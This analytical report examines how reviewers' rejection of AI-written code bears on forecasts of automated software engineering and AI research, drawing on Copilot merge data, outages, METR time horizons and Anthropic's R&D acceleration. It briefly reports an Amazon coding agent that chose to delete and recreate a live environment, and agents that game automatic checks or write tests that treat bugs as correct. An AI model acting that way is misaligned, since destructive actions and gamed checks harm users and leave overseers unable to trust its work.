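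A low revert rate can miss incomplete fixes, as one of Copilot's changes to .NET shows. A developer reported that .NET's functions for decoding Base64, a way of writing data as text, gave a false error in one situation involving spaces and a small output buffer. Copilot fixed that case, reviewers asked for more tests, and the team merged the change. The same developer then found other variations of the bug and had to open another pull request. Copilot's fix counts as a success by every measure of merging and survival because the code was correct and stayed in place, even though it solved only part of the problem.

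Copilot's tests carry a similar risk. About two thirds of the lines it added to the project were tests, and Toub warns that it sometimes writes tests that treat existing faulty behavior as correct. Such a test passes when merged and fails later, when a developer fixes the bug.

Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Toub was one of the two heaviest users of the agent in the project. But the other users had similar results. The ten most active had a combined merge rate of 69%, and the remaining 60 had 66%.

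### Outages linked to AI

Merge and revert rates can't measure serious failures such as outages. News organizations have linked several outages to AI, but the companies involved often dispute the cause, and few of the cases clearly involve AI-written code.

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that it was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denies that AI was the cause, blames an employee's misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission. The reported mistake was an action the agent took, not a fault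 in code it had submitted for review. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

More than 22,000 users reported problems during an outage of Amazon's online shop in March 2026, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. But Amazon's reply covered outages from a single week, so it doesn't fully address the reported pattern over several months.

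AI also played an indirect part in some of the outages of November 2026. AI models had found so many security flaws that companies were rushing to install fixes, and some of the fixes broke things. Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked badly installed patches to failures at several banks and at the National Security Agency. This is evidence about how companies test and install fixes, and it doesn't show that an AI wrote the faulty ones. Microsoft's email service also failed in that period, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces that outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made servers stop responding when their load increased.

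We can't calculate from these incidents how often AI-written code fails. We would need to know how many AI-written changes the companies put into service and how many of them caused an incident. To compare the two, we would need the same figures for human-written changes. If AI writes 69% of a company's code, as it did at Google by March 2026, we would expect it to have written the faulty code in about 69% of incidents even if its work were as reliable as people's.

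Surveys have the same problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. Of 300 engineering leaders at large US and British companies, 81% said their organization had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Because large companies make so many changes, that share could be high even if AI-written changes rarely caused incidents. If each company had put 1,000 AI-written changes into service, and each change had the same independent chance of causing an incident, a chance of about 1 in 600 would be enough for 81% of the companies to have at least one. With 10,000 changes each, about 1 in 6,000 would be enough.

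A company with records like Google's could calculate how often AI-written code causes incidents by tracing each incident to the lines that caused it and checking whether AI or a person wrote them. No company appears to have published this rate.

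## How should forecasts of automated software engineering allow for rejected work?

Forecasts of automated software engineering often start from the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. In the underlying measurements, a task usually counts as complete when the agent's work passes an automatic check, whether or not a reviewer would accept it. If reviewers reject the same share of passing work at every task length, forecast dates should move later by a fixed number of months, probably between three and sixteen at the current pace. If they reject more of it on longer tasks, the length of tasks on which agents produce acceptable work is also growing more slowly than the measurements suggest.

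### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

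Growth used to be slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the faster pace was probably temporary. Its author thought much of the gain came from using more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that companies could not keep increasing the amount so quickly. The author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows little sign of one.

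METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group graded its earlier set of tasks, which are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with criteria that a program can check. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for runs where the agent exploited the check instead of doing the work, and corrects those scores. Finally, it fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

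These checks catch cheating but don't assess whether the code is readable or fits a project's design. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do substantially worse when graded on the whole result. The human times also come from people with little or no knowledge of the project, so an experienced team member might finish a 27-hour task much faster.

The horizons themselves have error bars of about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026), which equals 3.6 months of growth either way at the current pace. The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This helps in estimating the delay caused by a constant rejection rate, which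 depends on the doubling time and not on the current horizon.

### How rejection shortens the horizon

Suppose that reviewers accept a constant share *m* of the work that passes the tests. If an agent passes on a share p(t) of tasks of length t, reviewers accept its work on m × p(t) of them. The *accepted horizon* is the length at which this product is 50%:

m × p(t) = 0.5, so p(t) = 0.5 ÷ m

With m = 0.7, the agent has to pass the tests 71% of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.7) for reviewers to accept half of its work. It can do that only on shorter tasks. To find out how much shorter, we need the curve that relates success to length. METR uses a logistic curve:

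p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the ordinary 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.5 ÷ m and solving for t gives

accepted horizon = h × (2m − 1)^(1/β)

The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon determines β. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, 1/β is ln 5 ÷ ln 4, or 1.16. With m = 0.7, the accepted horizon is 0.4^1.16, or 0.345, times the ordinary one. This 2.9-fold reduction turns a 27-hour horizon into one of about nine hours. Making up the difference takes 1.53 doublings, or about 5.5 months at the current pace.

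The table shows the same calculation for other acceptance rates, and for a flatter curve on which the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon:

| Passing work accepted (m) | Horizon shrinks by, ratio of 5 | Delay in months | Horizon shrinks by, ratio of 10 | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3-fold | 1.3 | 1.4-fold | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.8-fold | 3.1 | 2.3-fold | 4.4 |
| 70% | 2.9-fold | 5.5 | 4.6-fold | 7.9 |
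| 60% | 6.5-fold | 9.7 | 14-fold | 13.9 |
| 58% | 8.4-fold | 11.0 | 21-fold | 15.8 |
| 50% or less | No length qualifies | – | No length qualifies | – |

The delay rises steeply as m approaches 50%, because the agent then has to pass almost every time, which it does only on very short tasks. The 58% row uses the corrected acceptance rate from METR's maintainer reviews. METR's direct estimates of the drop were about sixfold for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and twentyfold for GPT-5, so the formula's result is about the right size.

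If reviewers accept 50% or less of the patches that pass the tests, they would refuse at least half of an agent's work even if every patch passed. Such an agent can still be useful. The maintainers' uncorrected acceptance rate was 39%, so there is no task length at which they would accept half of the agent's work (a 50% horizon), but there is one at which they would accept a quarter. On the steeper curve, that length is about a seventh of the length at which the agent passes the tests a quarter of the time.

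The same rejection rate would cause a longer delay if the trend were slower. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, an acceptance rate of 70% would cause a delay of nearly 11 months instead of 5.5.

### Is the 80% horizon really a fifth of the 50% horizon?

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, a ratio of 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10.

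Part of the increase probably comes from the way METR fits the curve. METR (2026) explains that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and that these failures make the fitted curve too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

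METR also tried a version in which every model's curve has the same slope. This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative, and it implies a ratio of about 5.2 for Opus 4.6. A ratio of 5 therefore still seems sensible, and 10 is better treated as pessimistic.

The choice would matter more if the two horizons were really diverging. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had risen together until recently, and one added that some METR staff also suspected noise in the latest 50% figures. If the divergence is real, the same rejection rate causes a longer delay with each new generation of models. At an acceptance rate of 70%, increasing the ratio from 5 to 10 adds about 2.4 months to the delay.

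The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in the acceptance rate can change the accepted horizon a lot. This may be one reason METR's maintainer horizons of 2 and 8 minutes looked so low, and it suggests that a modest improvement could raise such a model's horizon to half an hour quite quickly. According to Fithian, going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

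### What if reviewers accept less of the longer work?

A constant m delays the trend but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Nobody has tested whether m stays constant as tasks get longer, and it may not, because a longer patch has more places for a fault and more design decisions that a maintainer may dislike. In METR's 2025 study, no attempt at the longer tasks produced a mergeable patch, though too few attempts passed the tests to establish a pattern.

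In an invented example, reviewers accept 70% of passing work on one-hour tasks, and five percentage points less each time the task length doubles. A model with an ordinary horizon of 27 hours then has an accepted horizon of about 4 hours, compared with about 9 if the acceptance rate stays at 70%. When the ordinary horizon doubles to 54 hours, the accepted horizon rises only to a little under 6. At that rate, it doubles about every seven months instead of every 3.6. It can never reach 16 hours, however well agents do on the tests, because the acceptance rate falls to 50% at that length.

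This example assumes that reviewers treat new models' work just as they treated old models' work. If acceptance improves over time, the accepted horizon instead grows faster than the ordinary one. For example, if m is the same at every task length but rises from 60% to 80% in a year, the delay shrinks from 9.7 months to 3.1, and the accepted horizon grows 36-fold while the ordinary one grows tenfold. It is unclear from METR's five models whether acceptance is rising or falling.

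Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. Naam compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with the length of tasks that agents handle at the same success rate inside AI companies. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, instead of using METR's own measurements. An error in that extrapolation would distort both the gap and its growth.

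Measuring at 80% success also magnifies the gap. Some real tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as a request that is impossible or too vague. If 19% of tasks failed for such reasons, the formula with a ratio of 5 would give a 32-fold gap at 80% success but only a 1.7-fold gap at 50%. Naam's 33-fold figure is therefore compatible with a delay of about three months at 50% success.

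Other data from OpenAI suggest a larger gap than the one at 50%. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the steeper curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would pass the tests on 87% of three-hour tasks, so the difference would be explained if about 53% of the work that passed were accepted. But the models and kinds of task differ, and rejection is only one possible cause.

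### How much work has to be accepted for an agent to save time?

The 50% threshold is a convention, and a developer deciding whether to use an agent has a different question to answer. Every attempt costs time for writing the prompt and reviewing the result. An accepted attempt saves the time the developer would have spent on the task, and a rejected one saves nothing. If reviewers accept a share *a* of attempts, then

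net gain per attempt = a × time saved − (prompting + review time)

The gain is zero when

a = (prompting + review time) ÷ time saved

Suppose prompting and review take 20 minutes per attempt and an accepted patch saves 60 minutes. The break-even acceptance rate is one third. At 40% acceptance, each attempt gains 4 minutes on average (24 − 20), and at 80% it gains 28 (48 − 20), so doubling the acceptance rate makes the agent seven times as valuable. A developer whose acceptance rate is just above break-even might reasonably see little point in using an agent, and then find it very useful after one upgrade.

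The same calculation applies to the nine pull requests that Toub started from a phone during a flight. Seven were merged after an estimated five to nine hours of review in total, so each merged pull request had to save between 43 and 77 minutes just to offset the review time. That seems plausible for a change to .NET, but the story might make the work sound much more effortless than it was.

On long tasks, the break-even rate can be very low. If a person spends two hours on the prompt and review for a 27-hour task, using an agent saves time on average as long as at least one attempt in 13 succeeds. Agents are therefore worth trying on tasks well beyond their accepted horizon, provided that review time grows more slowly than task length. It may not, because a careful review of a week's work can easily take a day.

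Repairing rejected patches lowers the threshold further. If a developer in the 20-and-60-minute example could repair every rejected patch in 26 minutes, the average METR's reviewers estimated, the agent would save 14 minutes per attempt (60 − 20 − 26) even if no patch were mergeable as submitted. Raising acceptance from 40% to 80% would then add about 10 minutes per attempt instead of 24. These figures leave out the extra time needed to find the faults.

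Faults that reviewers miss reduce the gain. If 5% of accepted patches each require two hours of extra work later, the gain at 80% acceptance falls from 28 minutes to about 23.

### What happened when developers used AI?

METR's productivity trials tested whether AI saves time overall, including the time developers spend on prompts, reviews and repairs. In both trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). Models already had time horizons of about an hour by then, so a time horizon can be a poor guide to how much time an agent saves.

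The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the original developers' result was still a large change from the slowdown in the first trial.

The true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half of their work. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse to take part.

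Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while agents ran in the background, so they had difficulty saying how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI. A trial that measures only time can't show whether the faster version was as good.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who benefited most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. If the tasks that developers held back were like those they expected AI to shorten substantially, including them would raise the overall estimate, but probably not to the very large speed-ups that some developers report for themselves.

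In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* concluded that newer models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR has since piloted a different design in which everyone does the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

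The trial is evidence that better models still produce real gains when a person works alongside them. It doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it, because both groups used AI. The trial also measured success by the script's running time, which a computer can check, so it doesn't show whether a maintainer would have wanted the code.

### The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

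The strongest evidence against a large discount comes from projects that agents finished in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the work in 11 days.

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex (November 2026). One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. That engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Even one person working for a year puts in about 2,000 hours, which is more than 70 times METR's longest horizon.

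In both cases, the new version had to pass an existing program's tests or match its behavior, so nobody had to decide which features the project wanted or what they should do. Reviewing every line by hand would also have been impractical, because someone reading 500 lines an hour would need more than 1,000 hours to get through a program of Bun's original size. Automatic checks must have replaced most of a maintainer's ordinary review, so passing the tests was nearly the same as being accepted.

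The rewrites don't show that agents have a time horizon of 2,000 hours. METR counts a job as one long task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. A translation can often proceed piece by piece, with tests to catch mistakes along the way. Engineers supervised both projects. People are also more likely to write about a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned, and it is too early to know how easy the new code will be to maintain.

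Still, a forecast based on the maintainer reviews alone would hardly have predicted these projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher gives similar examples: agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. The researcher also thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours supports that view.

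A forecast should use different acceptance rates for different kinds of work. If people accept 95% of passing work where an existing program defines success, the delay is about three weeks. If they accept 55% of passing work on new features in a project with demanding maintainers, it is about 14 months. These rates are guesses, but a single average would give the wrong date for both kinds of work.

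### A lasting brake or a short delay?

Rejection could hold back automation for a long time if agents keep improving faster at what computers can check than at what reviewers want. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding because tests can score each attempt automatically. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and models did worse in METR's own tests on tasks that call for judgment. A maintainer's preference for a simple design that will still work in five years is hard to train for because success is hard to define and takes years to confirm.

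*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, even though the two models in the title lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The result covers one employer's work and not code review in particular, but it shows that the models of late 2026 had not closed the gap between high scores and acceptable work.

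One reason to expect a short delay is that METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults. Microsoft's merge rate for Copilot also rose sharply after the team improved the agent's setup. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers' agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. This is a company's account of its own product, but it is what we would expect if acceptance were keeping up with longer tasks.

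Feedback could shorten the delay a good deal. If acceptance starts at the 58% found in METR's reviews and one round of comments lets the agent fix half of the rejected patches, acceptance rises to 79% and the delay falls from 11 months to a little over three. If that round takes a reviewer 10 minutes per rejected patch, it adds about 4 minutes of review per passing patch. Assuming each accepted patch saves 60 minutes, the additional acceptances save nearly 13 minutes per passing patch. An AI reviewer could also do some of this work.

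A short delay is more plausible for faults that someone can describe in an instruction or a comment, such as missing tests or a duplicated function. It is less convincing where maintainers still have to work out what they want, as with DataFusion's subqueries. A shortage of reviewers could also hold back automation, even if every patch were good enough to merge.

A study could separate these explanations by asking maintainers to review code from several generations of models, on tasks that take people from 15 minutes to several days. Each agent would get one chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. If maintainers accepted more of the newer models' work at every task length, a forecaster could treat rejection as a delay that shrinks over time. If acceptance stayed low on the longest tasks even after the agents responded, the forecaster would need a slower trend for that kind of work.

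## What do acceptance data imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

The companies that develop AI models also use coding agents in their own research, and forecasts of the fastest AI progress depend on how much the agents speed up that research. Merge rates from open-source projects are a poor guide to this speedup. They probably understate how useful agents are for writing research code, because much of it has no maintainer to satisfy, but they overstate how useful agents are for research as a whole, because someone has usually decided what is worth doing before an agent opens a pull request. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

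### How research code differs from a pull request

Suppose an agent writes a script to test on a small model whether changing the order of the training data improves the model. The researcher looks at the result the next morning and nobody opens the script again, so it doesn't matter if the script duplicates a helper function or ignores the house style. Faults like these accounted for more of the rejections among the later Anthropic models in METR's maintainer reviews, so some of the rejected patches would have been good enough for a single experiment. But many people depend for years on the software that runs large training jobs, and a laboratory's standards for it may be as strict as Microsoft's are for .NET.

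Some research also has results that can be measured directly. If the aim is to make a training script run faster, the script can be timed. An agent can then make 50 attempts and the researcher needs to look only at the best one, whereas a maintainer has to deal with every pull request.

Other differences make merge rates too optimistic a guide to automated AI research. Users may notice and report a bug in a product, but a bug in an experiment may only change a number in the results. If an agent's script let test questions into the training data, it would run without errors and the method being tested would look like a success. The researchers might then spend a month and a lot of computing power building on a false result.

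Research also requires people to choose what to try. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Coding benchmarks and pull requests mostly cover building, and in an open-source project, the list of issues already determines much of what to pursue. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for all six kinds of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. No automatic test can show that an experiment was the right one to run, and finding out may take months.

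### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by looking at the models the research produced. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

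METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of the team shared this conclusion.

On the main published measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

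The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Unreleased models also made a difference. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which can be long before its public release. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

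The index measures finished models, so it already reflects whatever code the researchers rejected or had to repair. A discarded patch did not raise any model's score. Reducing METR's estimate of doubled progress by an acceptance rate from open-source reviews would therefore be a mistake, because it would count the rejected and repaired code twice.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

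METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take up to two days, so people never tried some ideas, and that they now test many more with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

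The 80% is much harder to check than the rise in scores. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on AI's share.

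There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the models, mostly for analyzing data. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its finding went against its own prediction.

The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed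 the threshold already. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it had already done so.

METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration so far has come mainly from researchers working with AI, so its size depends on how much of their work AI can take over.

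### Why 80% of the code is not 80% of the work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

These two figures don't show that Claude had taken over 80% of the programming. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640. The engineer still writes the other 160, which is 60% more than before. At eight times the output, people would write less code than before only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5%. The true share may well be above 87.5%, since Anthropic says only that it is more than 80%.

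Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool used for one afternoon, so it can be useful without replacing any human labor. Counting lines also gives a line that took an hour of thought the same weight as a line of routine setup. At Google, AI's share of new code rose to 69%, but its changes took up more of reviewers' time.

Agent hours are no easier to interpret than lines of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that Anthropic's employees used interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. But an agent can spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, or the reverse.

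Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so if the agents' output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which suggests they no longer try to check everything. This is the same shortage of attention that Lamb described at DataFusion, except that a company can decide to read less of its own code.

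### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use *Amdahl's law* to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same formula applies to a person's work:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster those tasks become. If AI makes 70% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the other 30% takes as long as before, and the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 5.3.

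Review and rework reduce s. Take a job that a researcher could do by hand in ten hours. With an agent, it takes an hour to write the instructions and check the result, so s is 10 if every attempt is good enough. Now suppose the researcher rejects 40% of attempts, close to the corrected rate at which METR's maintainers rejected passing patches:

| What happens to rejected work | Average hours per job | s | Speed-up, f = 0.7 | Speed-up, f = 0.9 |
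|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is rejected | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| The researcher repairs it in 2.5 hours | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| The researcher does the job again by hand | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

How much rejection reduces the speed-up from AI depends greatly on whether the rejected work is worth repairing. The reduction also grows as AI does more of the work. The same repairs cut the speed-up by about a sixth when AI handles 70% of the work and by about a third when it handles 90%.

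Better code has a limited effect on research speed while f, the share of a researcher's work that AI does, is low. If AI did 70% of the work perfectly and instantly, the researcher would be only about 3.3 times as fast. At that point, the researcher would gain more from an agent that could help with the remaining 30% than from better code.

That remainder can include time spent waiting for computers. If an experiment used to take two days to program and three days to run, and AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls from 5 days to 3.2. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but only if they have the computing power. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI is not the only possible reason.

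### Do researchers really work 12 times faster?

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October. By Amdahl's law, that would be possible only if the work AI can't speed up used to take at most a twelfth of their time, or 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. This is hard to believe, because they also hold meetings, wait for training runs and decide what to try next.

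Evidence from OpenAI also suggests a smaller figure. Over the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successful attempts at four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may take only a minute, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already given little weight to a more formal staff survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People may be reporting how much faster they finish the tasks they now give to AI, including many they would once have skipped.

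The eightfold rise in merged code allows a rough check. Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they usually do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists often use the *Cobb–Douglas* formula for this. If coding and everything else matter equally, it becomes

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the code has little value, the factor is √4, or 2. These figures are for the spring, when the models were weaker, and AI must also have helped with some of the other work. Even so, the real speed-up of researchers' work is probably well below 12.

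### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026 included tasks closer to the part of research that has no automatic test. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's retelling of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

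The first task is the closest research equivalent of a maintainer review, because the people judging the work would also use it. The result is worse than in METR's code reviews, where maintainers approved about 39% of passing patches. But METR's staff are experts in this kind of work and may be hard to please. The maintainers also rejected many human patches, and a human colleague's first draft of an evaluation might not do well either. The philosophy task has a human comparison but is less like ordinary AI research.

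Models could still be getting better at judgment despite both results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes how Anthropic tested Claude's judgment about what to try next. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A second Claude model then compared each researcher's proposal for what to do next with the AI's, and rated the AI's as better in a meaningful share of cases. However, a Claude model may prefer suggestions that resemble its own, and nobody tried both steps to compare the results. Choosing the next step in fixing a crash is also a much narrower decision than choosing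 which research to pursue.

Faster experiments could make good judgment less important. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time it took to test one doesn't need to be as good at guessing which will work. This speed helps most when experiments are small and their results are clear. It helps much less with a training run that uses a large part of a company's computers, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to try ten of those.

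### From doubled progress to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, argues in three steps that AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If growth in compute stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra's assumptions imply a 2.5 to 3 times speedup in methods, and she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

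Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra applies the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, so finding them 2 to 3 times faster requires labor to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the speed-up needed to maintain the pace. That brings the estimate to about 10 times, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

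The figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because the calculation is so sensitive to the overall pace it starts from. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration and the first two steps are otherwise the same, an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one implies that labor is about 2 times as fast, while a pace of 3 times the old one implies that it is 18 times as fast. METR said that neither pace would be surprising.

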